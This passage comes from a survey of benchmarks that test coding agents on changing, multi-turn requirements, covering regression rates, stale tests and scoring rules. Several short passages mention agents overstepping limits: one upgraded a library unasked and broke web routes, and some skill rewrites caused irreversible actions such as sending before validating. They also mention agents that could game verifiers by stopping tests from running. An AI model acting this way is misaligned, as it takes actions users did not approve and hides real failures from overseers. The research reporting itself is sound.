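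The 15.4% recovery rate makes agents look worse at repair than they probably are. A requirement that stays broken for three turns makes all three fail, and each counts as another chance to recover. Nearly half of the failed turns, 354 of the 733, come from nine tasks written in TypeScript, and agents recovered in only 14 of those turns. Outside those nine tasks, the recovery rate is 26%. Each correction describes at most two problems, so an agent with more faults may not be told about all of them before its two corrections run out. Hy4-Preview, a Tencent model that is also one of the 12 contestants, writes the corrections from the failed checks.

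Agents rarely recover from failures on larger features without corrections. *FeatureArc*, from the same team, gave ten agents 73 tasks drawn from real project histories and didn't tell them about failures. Of the 525 runs with a failed turn, 14 (2.7%) ended with the whole feature working. In FeatureLoop, 27.5% of the 363 runs that received a correction ended in success. Corrections can't explain the whole difference, because the FeatureArc tasks require much more code. BOBA-Bench's agents also received no messages about failures, yet they completed 21% of the chains in which something had failed.

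*FeatureArc* also shows that ordinary regression tests at the last turn may not be enough. In 273 runs, the program passed the last turn's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, but in 69 of these (25.3%) it failed a separate check of the whole feature. Most of these failures came from old mistakes that the agent had never repaired. Among runs that passed the new-behaviour tests at every turn, only 7.3% failed the whole feature's new-behaviour tests at the end.

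### Why agents don't notice

Agents usually test their work. In *FeatureArc*, 73.8% of turns ended with the agent's own tests passing, but the new behaviour passed the hidden tests in only 52.7% of those turns. It passed in 45.2% of the turns where the agent's own tests failed, so an agent's test results were a weak indicator of whether its work was correct. In 94.9% of cases, agents never noticed the mistake in the turns after a failure. Three language models assigned these labels, and a person who independently labelled 60 such turns agreed on 56.

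In 198 of FeatureLoop's 263 failed runs with corrections (75.3%), the agent either didn't test the function the way a user would reach it or tested a substitute. One agent tested an internal routine for merging data, which worked, but the live service still used the old code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* attributes only 13 of the 263 failures mainly to a regression. More often, the new code behaved incorrectly, the program no longer ran, or the new code was never connected to the part the user sees. The team assigned these causes in one pass through the logs and reports no independent check.

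### Equal scores, different repair and retention

Four models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks with corrections. The table compares them with GPT-6 Astra, which completed the most, and Grok 4.6, which retained the least.

| Model | Tasks completed | Failed turns repaired | Requirements retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 57 of 57 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 4 of 47 (8.5%) | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
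| Kimi K3 | 43 | 9 of 56 (16.1%) | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | 14 of 57 (24.6%) | 52 of 62 (83.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 61 of 62 (98.4%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 39 | 18 of 73 (24.7%) | 33 of 46 (71.7%) |

DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired twice as many failed turns as V4.1 Flash, but it broke ten requirements it had already met, while V4.1 broke one. An agent that breaks things and repairs them can get the same final score as one that rarely breaks them, but the second is much better for a user who relies on the program between turns.

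These profiles rest on few events, so a single bad run can change them substantially. Grok 4.6 repaired the first turn of a task for NextChat, a chat application, but at the second turn it introduced an error that crashed the program. It then added features for four more turns without fixing the crash. This run accounts for 15 of the 35 regressions the team logged for Grok 4.6. The gap in repairs between the two DeepSeek models could also be due to chance.

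FeatureLoop also has a combined score that rewards early success. A turn gets a weight of 1 if the behaviour works before the user asks for it, or if it is the first turn of the task and succeeds at once. A later turn that succeeds at once gets 0.5. If any turn needs correction, including the first, its weight starts at 0.5 and is multiplied by 0.4 for each correction. A turn that still fails after two corrections gets 0. The score for a completed task is the geometric mean of its weights, and an uncompleted task scores 0.

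Under this rule, an agent that does exactly what the user asks on three successive turns scores (1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.63. To score 1, it would have to build the later features before the user mentioned them. The team found that an agent could safely do this from the earlier requests for only 16 of the 147 later requirement groups. Retention also doesn't count directly toward the score. Of the four tied models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash retained the most but has the lowest combined score by a small margin.

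### What an add-only benchmark can't test

A FeatureLoop agent never has to remove anything the user asked for. For example, the Excalidraw user couldn't ask to replace the Grow menu with a toolbar button, because the checks from turn 1 require the menu. The user could ask for an additional button, and an agent that removed the menu would then fail. FeatureLoop therefore can't catch an agent that keeps obsolete behaviour, whereas EvoCode-Bench can do so with its conflict turns.

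The baseline suite must also pass at every turn, so the user can't ask for a change to anything the original project's tests cover. Real projects do drop old behaviour, as the excused tests in BOBA-Bench suggest.

Because FeatureLoop never withdraws a requirement, an agent that never deletes or replaces old behaviour has an advantage there, although the same habit would count against it in EvoCode-Bench. GPT-6 Astra's perfect retention shows that it can preserve behaviour the user still wants, but not whether it can tell when the user no longer wants it.

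### SlopCodeBench: a rule that quietly changes

A benchmark that only extends programs can still contain superseded requirements. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems with 196 turns in total. The agent starts each problem with an empty folder and gets a new conversation at each turn, so it has to infer the earlier requirements from its own code. All tests from earlier turns remain in the suite as regression tests.

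In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches source code. At turn 1, the program must scan only Python files. A search rule that names no language applies to Python, and a rule may not name any other language. At turn 2, the program must also search JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule that names no language applies to all three languages. If a turn-1 test required the program to ignore a match in a JavaScript file, every correct program would fail that test from turn 2 onwards.

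Orlanski and colleagues don't say whether the suite contains such a test, and they describe no procedure for retiring one. They reviewed every problem to confirm it could be solved, but they don't report running a reference solution against all the tests. FeatureLoop's rule that every later reference state must pass the earlier checks would have exposed such a conflict.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all tests on 29 of the 196 turns (14.8%) and all tests except the regression tests on 55 (28.1%). So nearly half of the turns that would have passed a test of the current turn alone failed an old test. Much of this gap probably comes from old mistakes that the agent never repaired, since it gets no feedback and one early mistake can make every later turn fail. Any stale checks would also widen the gap.

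Orlanski and colleagues also measured code quality, which tests of behaviour don't cover. They defined "structural erosion" as the share of a program's complexity found in functions with many branches. It rose in 77% of runs. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight turns as the agent added branches. Structural erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 human projects.

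The data don't support the idea that messy code causes the later failures. Erosion had almost no correlation with success at the next turn (−0.018) and a slightly stronger one with the next turn's cost (0.167). Instructions to write cleaner code lowered erosion for three GPT models, but none of them passed more turns. A fourth model, MiniMax M2.7, passed five turns with the instructions and four without them, a difference too small to mean much.

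### Switch-SWE: returning to unfinished work

*Switch-SWE* also uses requests that only extend a task, but it tests whether an agent can return to the task after working on something else. Each of its 200 tasks has two versions. In one, the agent receives all the requests in a row. In the other, it works on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between requests. Each task has its own copy of the files, so work on one can't overwrite work on another, but all five share a conversation.

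The verifier runs only on the final version of the main task, so it can't show when a requirement broke. Across seven agents, the interruptions lowered the solve rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Some of these failures happened only at submission. One agent made the right changes in the right folder, but then collected changes from all five folders and never produced a usable submission.

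An example from Click, a library for building command-line programs, is closer to the failures in FeatureLoop. The user first asked for a change in how the program handles the default values of options, and later extended the rule to defaults that a function calculates. The agent passed every test when it worked without interruptions, but when interrupted it handled the calculated defaults and left the earlier rule unfinished for ordinary ones. It then failed four of the seven fail-to-pass tests but still passed all 732 pass-to-pass tests, so the project's existing tests did not detect the unmet request.

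As a remedy, the same study tested a tool that selected the parts of the conversation belonging to the current task. The tool raised the share of interrupted tasks solved from 31.5% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 43.0% to 46.5% for GLM-5.3. Adding a running record of each task's requirements, progress and remaining work raised the shares by another 4.5 and 2.0 points, respectively. These further gains amount to nine and four tasks, so they could be due to chance. They are still more direct evidence that a written list of requirements helps an agent than EvoCode-Bench could provide, because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without the record.

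## EvoWeb, Multi-step SWE and SWE-Journey: re-running old tests in part or at the end

Switch-SWE tests only the final version of a task, so it doesn't re-run old tests after every turn. Other benchmarks re-run a few old tests at each turn, or run the full suite only at the end. The table compares three schedules for a ten-turn task in which each turn adds four checks that no later request supersedes.

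| Schedule | Check runs in total | What the failure of an old check reveals |
|---|---|---|
| All checks so far, after every turn | 220 | The turn at which the behaviour broke |
| New checks and one old check, after every turn | 49 | A break at some point since that check last ran |
| New checks after every turn, all checks again at the end | 76 | A break at some point after the behaviour's own turn |

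EvoCode-Bench even runs the remaining assertions after one has failed, so a single run lists everything broken at that turn. With full re-testing, the number of test runs grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Ordinary software tests, like BOBA-Bench's, are usually fast enough for this. The growth matters more when a language model has to operate the program and judge the result, as in EvoWeb.

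### EvoWeb: one old test per turn

In EvoWeb, which Nukrai and colleagues released in October 2026, an agent builds a web application and extends it through nine follow-up requests. The agent keeps its files and conversation throughout and never sees a test result. The benchmark has 32 sequences, with a total of 288 follow-up requests.

After each follow-up, a browser agent (a language model that clicks and types in a web browser) runs five tests. Three functional tests check the new feature. One integration test usually checks that the new feature works with an earlier one it depends on. One backward test repeats a test from an earlier request word for word.

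One application manages a page of links. The sixth request is for a pin that moves a link to the top of its group and buttons that reorder links. A functional test checks that unpinning a link returns it to its old position. The integration test moves a link in the manager and checks that the new order appears in the preview, a feature from the third request. The backward test checks the visibility of a scheduled link, which also comes from an earlier request.

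The language model that wrote the requests also chose the backward tests, favouring features that later requests rely on. At least five of requests 2 to 9 must be retested, so up to three may never be. The total of about 1,600 tests per model implies that the first request has five. If so, there are 37 different earlier tests by turn 10, and the browser agent repeats one of them. Repeating all earlier tests at every turn would take about 7,400 browser tests per model. The current 1,600 take about 20 hours on one machine, although Nukrai and colleagues shorten this by running the sequences in parallel.

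If an agent breaks a feature that the backward test doesn't cover, the fault may go unnoticed. A later backward test might still find it, but the fault would then seem newer than it is. Which features the test covers could also distort the regression rate. An agent has more chances to break a feature that later requests rely on, but it is also more likely to notice when that feature stops working.

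### How EvoWeb avoids stale tests

Each follow-up must add a new capability in a different part of the interface, and tests may refer only to things the requests explicitly asked for. A second model checks every sequence against twelve rules, and the first model gets one attempt to fix any violations. People then review the remaining sequences. These steps removed 8 of the 40 candidate sequences.

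The twelve rules, as Nukrai and colleagues summarize them, don't include a direct check that each backward test is still valid after later requests. In the links example, the user also asks the agent to pin "Merch Store" above "Newsletter". Any earlier test that expected "Newsletter" to come first would then fail a correct program.

EvoWeb has no reference solutions that could reveal such a conflict, so Nukrai and colleagues pooled all runs of the five strongest models, apparently 13 per request. Every test received full marks in at least two of those runs. For 284 of the 288 follow-up requests, at least one application passed all five tests at the same point. People inspected the other four requests and found no conflicting requirements.

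Pooling existing runs takes almost no extra work, but it provides weaker evidence than a reference solution. It shows that five tests, only one of them old, can pass together, but a full suite at turn 10 would contain 41 tests, and pooling doesn't show that a single application could pass them all.

The browser agent that judges the tests also makes mistakes. In an audit of 300 test runs, it gave full marks to 7 of the 62 that people had scored as failures. At that error rate, if the errors were independent, a test that no program could pass would still get at least two false passes in 13 runs about 44% of the time. The number of runs that passed each test would be more informative, but Nukrai and colleagues report only that it was at least two.

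### Regressions, repairs and inconsistent verdicts

Each backward test has a verdict from the turn that introduced it. The next table compares that verdict with the later one, across all runs of the 14 models. The figures are rounded.

| First verdict | Later pass | Later partial pass | Later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 94.8% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Partial pass | 21.3% | 58.6% | 20.1% |
| Failure | 21.0% | 8.1% | 71.0% |

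Of the tests that had passed, 5.2% no longer did, while 29.0% of those that had failed improved. Nukrai and colleagues attribute the improvements to repairs made during later requests.

A backward test that fails has often failed before. In the audit sample, the browser agent passed 74% of tests, partly passed 7% and failed 19%. If the first verdicts on backward tests split the same way, only about one in six later failures would be on a test that had originally passed, and most of the rest would be on features that had never worked. Counting regressions requires starting from the tests that once passed, as FeatureLoop's retention rate does.

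Even then, a changed verdict may be an error by the browser agent that judges the tests. In the audit, the agent's verdict matched the human label on 88 of the 100 backward tests, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.71. Across the whole audit, 24 of the 37 disagreements came from 39 cases in which the screenshots weren't clear enough and people had to open the application themselves.

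The published audit counts allow a rough estimate of how often verdicts would change if the application stayed the same. The inference below assumes that the browser agent makes independent errors each time, at the rates found in the audit.

| Change of verdict | Observed in EvoWeb | Expected from judging errors alone |
|---|---|---|
| A test that passed no longer does | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| A test that failed improves | 29.0% | 33.0% |
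| A test that failed now passes fully | 21.0% | 19.6% |

Judging errors could therefore account for all the apparent regressions and nearly all the apparent repairs. They probably account for fewer, because a model that misreads a page once is likely to misread it again, which leaves the verdict unchanged. Agents surely break and repair some features, but we can't tell how many from these figures. Nukrai and colleagues acknowledge that some changes reflect the judge, but they don't report running it twice on an unchanged application, which would directly measure how often its verdicts change on their own.

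### How one wrong verdict affects the score

EvoWeb's main score, called Grade, averages over users with different levels of patience. Let a(r) be the average test score for request r, between 0 and 1, and let m(r − 1) be the lowest score on any earlier request, with m(0) = 1. A user with tolerance t gives up after the first request that scores below t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives, for R requests,

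Grade = (1/R) Σᵣ a(r) × m(r − 1).

Early mistakes therefore lower the Grade more than later ones. If the judge wrongly fails one backward test in an otherwise perfect run, the Grade falls from 1 to 0.82 at turn 2, but only to 0.98 at turn 10. Fail-stop scoring, which assumes that every user leaves after the first imperfect request, is harsher. Claude Fable 5 has the highest Grade, 0.694, but would score 0.208 under fail-stop scoring, while Qwen3.8 would rise from ninth place to second.

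Nukrai and colleagues calculated the Grade separately for each kind of test. Across eight models, it averaged 0.58 for backward tests, 0.55 for functional tests and 0.51 for integration tests, and each model's scores followed the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models whose failures they examined, often gave each page its own copy of the data, so records added on one page never reached pages built later. An integration test would expose this fault, but a backward test on the original page could still pass.

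### Multi-step SWE: most verifiers re-test old behaviour

EvoWeb's follow-up requests are usually a few sentences long. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark released in November, gives agents two to four hours for each turn. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 turns each, for a total of 574 turns, and the agent always continues from its own files. It can repair earlier work at any later turn, and the evaluation software scores every turn, even after a failure.

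The tasks are of four kinds:

- In 18 optimization tasks, the agent makes a library faster, one group of functions at a time, without changing its output.
- In 18 feature tasks, it follows the releases of a real project, such as a database engine.
- In 20 version-upgrade tasks, it writes a program from scratch and carries it through successive versions of a standard, such as the programming language Lua from 5.1 to 5.5.
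- In 13 migration tasks, it moves an old program to newer versions of the software it depends on.

Most of the verifiers test the new requirements and re-test behaviour from earlier turns. Zeng and colleagues don't list or explain the exceptions. According to Harbor's *Multi-step Tasks*, the documentation for the task format, each turn has its own folder of tests and can also use a shared one. Old tests run again only if the task's author includes them.

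Zeng and colleagues state that at every turn of an optimization task, the verifier checks the output of all functions optimized so far. They don't mention re-timing the earlier functions, so an agent could perhaps slow one down again without losing credit.

In other tasks, it is harder to tell which earlier tests the verifier repeats. In one task, the agent implements 14 hard forks, or rule-changing upgrades, of the Ethereum blockchain in order. Of the 36 attempts by nine models, three earned full credit at the Prague fork and six at the next one, Osaka. At least three attempts therefore earned full credit at Osaka without earning it at Prague, although Prague's main additions remain part of the rules. These agents may have finished the Prague features late, or Osaka's verifier may not test them fully. The published table counts only the test cases for each new fork, so it doesn't show which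 explanation is correct.

### What upgrades and migrations still require

Some later turns replace behaviour that an earlier turn required. For example, Lua 5.2 prints the result of 10/2 as "5", while Lua 5.3 distinguishes integers from other numbers and prints "5.0". A release of the parsing tool tree-sitter reverses a rule about which match takes precedence. After such a turn, the verifier checks for the new behaviour. Zeng and colleagues allow these changes only when they come from the turn's source, such as the official specification or release notes.

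This reduces the work of finding stale checks. For Lua 5.4, the verifier runs the official Lua 5.4 test suite, in which the language's maintainers have already updated the expected results. That suite also covers much of what stayed the same, so it re-tests old behaviour without repeating the benchmark's earlier tests. Multi-step SWE relies on a project's developers in this way once per release, and BOBA-Bench does something similar after every small change. Few private projects have an official suite for each version of their requirements.

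A migration starts from a working program, so the verifier can take the expected behaviour from the original. It replays recordings of what the original did, adjusted where the instructions document a change. For CityVoice, a web application moving from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to 8.1, the recordings cover web requests, scheduled jobs and email. The verifier also checks that the agent has removed outdated constructs, because hiding the warnings about them would leave the migration unfinished.

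In another migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Guice library without being asked, and two web requests began to go to the wrong place. A different run made the same upgrade but compared the program's behaviour with the original's, noticed the change and reversed it, and that run passed. Both runs might have passed a test of the requested migration alone.

Old tests protect earlier work only if they run. If the program doesn't build or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, the verifier scores the turn zero, so an agent can't pass by preventing tests from running.

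### Passed turns and solved tasks

A task counts as solved only if every turn passes. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its turns but solved the task in only 18.5% of its attempts, the best result among the nine models. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks had no successful attempt by any model. The next table pools results from all nine models.

| Kind of task | Attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Optimization | 15.0% |
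| Migration | 13.9% |
| Feature implementation | 5.1% |
| Version upgrade | 2.9% |

Agents may solve few version-upgrade tasks because they struggle to replace old behaviour or because they struggle to build the system in the first place, and the solve rates can't separate the two. All 20 of these tasks begin without an existing program, and the first turn alone can be very large. The reference solution for the first turn of the PHP task has about 37,000 lines of code. Fourteen of the 18 feature tasks also start from scratch, and agents rarely solve those either.

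Agents passed 70.2% of the turns that followed a passed turn and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Unrepaired faults probably explain part of this gap, especially where verifiers re-test old behaviour. Differences between models and tasks would also produce a gap, even if no faults carried over. Suppose half the attempts have a 70% chance of passing each turn and the other half have a 5% chance, regardless of earlier results. Agents would then pass 66% of the turns that followed a pass and 21% of those that followed a failure. Zeng and colleagues plan to start agents from the reference solution at each turn, which would help distinguish failures caused by inherited faults from those caused by difficult requests.

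The optimization family provides the clearest evidence about preserving old behaviour, because the required output never changes and the verifier covers every function optimized so far. The library's output was correct in 94.3% of 4,068 scored turns, and 88.2% of the failed turns had correct output but were too slow. However, these agents started with a complete, working library to compare against.

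### SWE-Journey: the full suite at the end

*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests each part of a task when the user thinks it is finished, and tests everything together only at the end. The benchmark was released in October and is unrelated to SWE-Milestone, which has a different Deng as first author. It has 30 tasks with 594 subtasks, which language models wrote and implemented. Each task has three stages of increasing difficulty.

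A language model, GLM-5.2, plays the user and reveals the requirements over a conversation that averages 18 turns. Its four roles range from a non-coder, who describes symptoms and sometimes suggests the wrong fix, to a software architect, who checks the work systematically. The software runs a stage's tests when the simulated user judges that stage complete, and runs the full suite when the session ends.

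Deng and colleagues removed stale checks by applying the reference changes for all subtasks and dropping every test that then failed or could not run. They also corrected the classification of old and new behaviour. The final suite has 6,332 fail-to-pass tests and 4,166 pass-to-pass tests. The rule resembles BOBA-Bench's, but uses only the final reference state. The score therefore omits temporary requirements and any useful behaviour that a later reference change broke by accident. Deng and colleagues don't say how many tests they dropped.

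Agents can also run into outdated tests in the project itself. In one session, Claude Opus 5 fixed missing spaces in date labels in Matplotlib, a charting library. It then reported that seven of the project's tests failed only because they still required the old, faulty text.

The table compares the scores during and after the session, averaged over 13 models. The first two columns use fail-to-pass tests, and the last uses pass-to-pass tests.

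| Simulated user | New behaviour, when the user believes a stage is done | New behaviour, at the end | Existing behaviour, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 20.2% | 23.0% | 84.6% |
| Product manager | 26.5% | 30.5% | 85.8% |
| New developer | 28.6% | 35.6% | 88.2% |
| Software architect | 78.1% | 78.5% | 97.5% |

Averaged over the four users, every model scored higher on new behaviour at the end, by a mean of 3.5 points. This is a net figure, so agents could have repaired 3.5% of the tests and broken none, or repaired 13.5% and broken 10%.

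With the software architect, five of the 13 models scored lower at the end than at the stage check. Qwen3.5-122B fell from 67.0% to 64.2%. If both scores cover the same tests, at least 2.8% of them broke after the stage check, and more if the agent also repaired some. The published scores give only the net change. A table of individual tests, like EvoWeb's comparison of first and later verdicts, would show how many broke and how many were repaired.

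### What a final check can't date or attribute

Existing behaviour is scored only at the end of the session. With a non-coder, an average of 15.4% of the pass-to-pass tests failed, but the score can't show at which turn the tests broke, or whether one bad edit broke many of them or the agent made a series of unrelated mistakes.

An agent may also fail at the end because of what the user asked for during the conversation. In the Matplotlib session, the user asked the agent to replace foreign month names with English ones because accented letters were disappearing, but the hidden task was to support those letters. Claude Opus 5 held back and asked for a decision. An agent that obeyed would have moved the program further from the required behaviour, and a final test would fail it just as it would fail a careless agent.

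The simulated user can lose confidence and leave before it has asked for everything, while the full suite presumably still covers the whole task. A failed test could then concern a requirement that was never active. Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements at once, without a conversation. These models passed an average of 60.3% of the fail-to-pass tests, compared with 21.8% when they worked with a non-coder and 75.9% with an architect. How the user communicates therefore has a large effect on the final score, so that score alone can't show how well the agent preserves its work.

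Saving the files after every turn would make a final check more informative. Harbor can already copy chosen files out of the workspace at each turn. If a test passed at turn 2 and failed at turn 18, an investigator could run it on the files from turn 10, then keep halving the interval. Four runs would find the turn where the test broke, if it broke only once and stayed broken. BOBA-Bench suggests that this would often work, since most tests that broke there stayed broken. Finding faults that the agent introduced and then repaired would require running the tests on every saved version.

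## Accumulated checks on an agent's prompt, skills and actions

The instructions that control an agent can regress just as a program can. Suppose a company edits the prompt of its customer-service agent (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) so that the agent reports abusive messages. The agent may then stop asking customers to confirm before it cancels an order. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, March 2026) tests prompts for such regressions.

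### From version 1 to version 2

An engineer first writes a specification with the agent's tools, its policies in order of priority, and a decision tree that gives the required action in each situation. One language model turns the specification into tests, and another edits the prompt until the agent passes the visible tests, while the rest stay hidden. Each test uses a scripted conversation and fixed tool replies, then checks which tools the agent called and what decision it reported. For example, a test can require the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an address.

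Rehan wrote specifications for four agents and then a version 2 of each, with two or three related changes. The customer-service agent gains a tool for reporting abuse, and the expense agent can send claims above the spending cap to a manager. The model that edits the prompt starts from the version 1 prompt and sees only tests written for version 2. Afterwards, the harness runs a held-out set of version 1 tests on the new agent:

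regression score = held-out version 1 tests passed by the version 2 agent / all held-out version 1 tests.

The held-out tests should cover only the version 1 behaviour that version 2 keeps. Rehan calls this "behaviors that must be preserved" but gives no further rule for choosing the tests. The choice is simple for the customer-service agent because version 2 preserves all version 1 behaviour. It is harder for the expense agent because a version 1 test that expects a flat refusal above the cap may be out of date in version 2, where the right response may be to ask a manager. Someone has to compare the two specifications and decide, and Rehan doesn't report a review of these decisions.

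Each version 2 specification had three runs. The percentages below are averages over the runs in which the agent eventually passed all the visible tests.

| Agent | Successful runs | Hidden version 2 tests passed | Regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2 of 3 | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| Data analysis | 2 of 3 | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 80.3% | 97.3% |
| Expense approval | 1 of 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
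| All four | 7 of 12 | 77.7% | 97.2% |

The average of 97.2% leaves out the five runs that failed. In some of them, fixing either of two tests broke the other, and two of the five failed because the generated tests contradicted each other. Agents in the failed runs may have kept less of their old behaviour than those in successful runs, so the average could be too high.

Unlike FeatureLoop's retention rate, the score also counts tests that the earlier agent may never have passed. Version 1 agents passed 97.3% of their own hidden tests. If the held-out tests are about as hard, an agent could score 97.2% with almost no regressions by failing the same tests as before. A single run per test is also weak evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same conversation. Rehan recommends 10 to 50 runs per test but didn't do them.

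The editing model never sees the version 1 tests, but the version 2 tests give it some protection against regressions because they cover the whole version 2 decision tree, including the unchanged branches. The result is therefore evidence for regenerating a suite from the complete current specification, as StaminaBench does. It doesn't show that an engineer can safely edit a prompt while testing only the new behaviour.

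### Deliberately faulty prompts

Rehan also looks for missing checks. For each agent, a language model receives a list of five to seven plausible faults, such as skipping the identity check, and writes one faulty version of the prompt per fault. The harness first confirms that the fault changes the agent's behaviour, then runs the visible tests to see whether any fail.

This exposed two gaps in the version 1 suites. In one of three runs, no test detected that the data-analysis agent was inventing numbers. In both successful runs for the incident-response agent, no test detected that it had stopped consulting the written incident procedures. The version 2 suites caught every working fault in all seven successful runs. Because both versions were tested against the same list of faults, this also checks whether the new suites can still detect old mistakes. The check covers only the faults on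 the list and leaves out the 13% of planned faults that never changed the agent's behaviour.

The whole procedure usually costs $2 to $3 per version in model use, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. Most of the human work goes into the specification, which must be precise enough for a model to derive consistent tests from it. If it leaves unclear whether "top customers" is ambiguous, one test may require the agent to ask what the user means and another may require an immediate answer.

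### Checks for skills that an agent rewrites

Some agents change their own instructions without a specification of what must be preserved. They keep a library of skills, which are stored instructions, often with code, for particular kinds of task. After a batch of tasks, a language model rewrites some of the skills, and a change that helps with the latest task can make a skill fail on tasks it used to handle. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) gives each skill a suite of eight checks and runs them before accepting a rewrite.

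For each skill, the software stores up to 64 past runs, with the task, the tool calls, the answer and whether the answer was right. A language model uses these runs to write the skill's requirements as checks. It also rewords the tasks so that a skill can't pass by reproducing a memorized answer. An outcome check requires an answer equivalent to the verified one, a trace check examines the steps the agent took, and a negative check forbids a fault seen in a failed run. If ordinary code can't tell whether two answers are equivalent, the majority of five language-model judgments decides.

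Yi and colleagues illustrate the need for trace checks with a skill that removes duplicate passages before ranking search results. A rewrite of the skill introduces a better ranking method but drops the step that removes duplicates. If the test inputs contain no duplicates, the answers stay the same and the outcome checks pass, but the trace check fails because the step is missing. However, a trace check also requires the skill to work in one particular way, so a new ranking method that correctly handled duplicates by itself would still fail.

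The software handles a proposed rewrite as follows.

1. It runs the rewritten skill on all eight checks.
2. If every check passes, the new version replaces the old one.
3. If more than half of the eight checks fail and are marked critical, it keeps the old version.
4. Otherwise, the model that wrote the new version sees the failures and gets up to three attempts to repair it.
5. If any check still fails after the last attempt, the old version stays.

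The checks don't change during repairs. Of the repaired versions that the software accepted, 9% made the agent worse at older tasks. This rose to 13% when a model wrote new checks from the history before each attempt, and to 24% when the model could see the proposed version while writing them, probably because it tends to write checks that fit what it sees.

Across 12 combinations of benchmark and rewriting method, the checks raised final accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points. They lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, because the software also rejects some useful rewrites.

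### How checks leave the suite

Every 50 rounds of tasks, a language model writes a new suite of checks from the stored runs and replaces any old check it doesn't select again. A check can therefore disappear even though nobody has withdrawn the behaviour it protects. After 1,000 rounds, only 78% of the groups of behaviour protected at the start still had a check. Carrying critical checks over from one suite to the next raised this to 91% and added little to the running time.

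Having a model rewrite the suite every 50 rounds worked better than keeping every check. Over the 1,000 rounds, accuracy on old tasks fell by 7.3 points with the rewritten suite and by 8.5 points with the suite that only grew. The growing suite also covered fewer of the old tasks, 81% against 86%. Yi and colleagues don't explain why a suite that never loses a check would cover less.

A new check enters the suite only if the currently accepted skill passes it. This rule keeps out many mistaken checks, but if a harmful rewrite has been accepted, it also keeps out any check that would expose the damage. BOBA-Bench has the same weakness when its developers break a function by accident. Yi and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of new checks fail this entry test, but their counts give 5% to 7%.

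Between these updates, the software can retire a check for two reasons. One is that an accepted rewrite has intentionally changed the required behaviour, and a check based on the new behaviour replaces the old one. This is the closest equivalent to removing a stale check, and it happened 7 to 12 times per 100 suite updates, depending on the benchmark. However, the published procedure accepts a rewrite only if it passes every check, so it is unclear how a rewrite that contradicts one gets accepted. Yi and colleagues also don't say who decides whether a change was intentional.

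If the benchmark has a known correct answer, called a gold label, and the rewritten skill gives it, the software also retires any outcome check that demands a different answer, so that the check doesn't block the rewrite.

### The audit and the seeded bugs

Yi and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 600 rewrites that they hadn't used to create or repair anything. Half were harmful, and the rest were harmless or beneficial. The suites wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless or beneficial rewrites (the false rollback rate) and accepted 11% of the harmful ones (the missed regression rate). When a model instead verified each rewrite once, without a lasting suite, the rates were 16% and 21%.

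The suites most often missed rewrites that narrowed a skill too far, accepting 14% of them. One such rewrite restricted a skill to a single customer, and none of the eight checks involved another customer. Increasing the suite to 12 checks lowered the 14% to 9%. On 150 rewrites that the agents had proposed in ordinary use, the suites had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.90 in the main audit. F1 combines both kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect verifier.

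In a separate study, Yi and colleagues planted bugs in the history of 60 skills and recorded the faulty outputs as verified successes, so the software wrote checks that required those outputs. The researchers then proposed the correct fix.

| | Checks never retired | Checks retired when the gold label contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes blocked | 31% | 8% |
| Fixes that a repair changed back to the faulty behaviour | 9% | 2% |
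| Missed regressions among ordinary harmful rewrites | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Retiring checks thus removed most of the obstruction. Missed regressions rose by 0.01, which is about the normal variation between runs. The second row resembles the BOBA-Bench case in which Claude Fable 5 restored a colon to satisfy outdated tests.

These figures measure the harm from checks that were wrong from the start because they were built on faulty history. This is close to, but not the same as, the harm from stale checks, which were right until the user changed the requirement. The study's remedy, retiring bad checks, also depends on a gold label that was correct all along. When a user changes a requirement, both the check and the gold label usually go out of date. A skill that follows the new request then contradicts both, and the software keeps the check unless someone corrects the label first. Yi and colleagues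 acknowledge that retiring checks can't compensate for a wrong gold label. For intentional changes, they report only how often checks were retired, not how often this was a mistake.

In another of their experiments, reversing one check in ten, so that it rejected the right behaviour, raised the rate of false rollbacks from 0.08 to 0.27. Making one in ten too strict, by requiring exact wording that a harmless rewrite might change, raised it to 0.21. With eight checks per skill, a random one-in-ten error rate would leave 57% of skills with at least one bad check (1 − 0.9⁸), and a single failed check is enough to reject a rewrite.

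### Requirements that change during a turn

Self-Regression-Test runs each skill on stored inputs and resets the environment afterwards, so its checks detect little of what an agent does to the outside world. They missed 47% of rewrites that caused an irreversible action, such as sending something before validating it. A verifier can check for such actions only by using a record of what the agent did. The benchmark *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) combines tests of the finished program with checks on that record.

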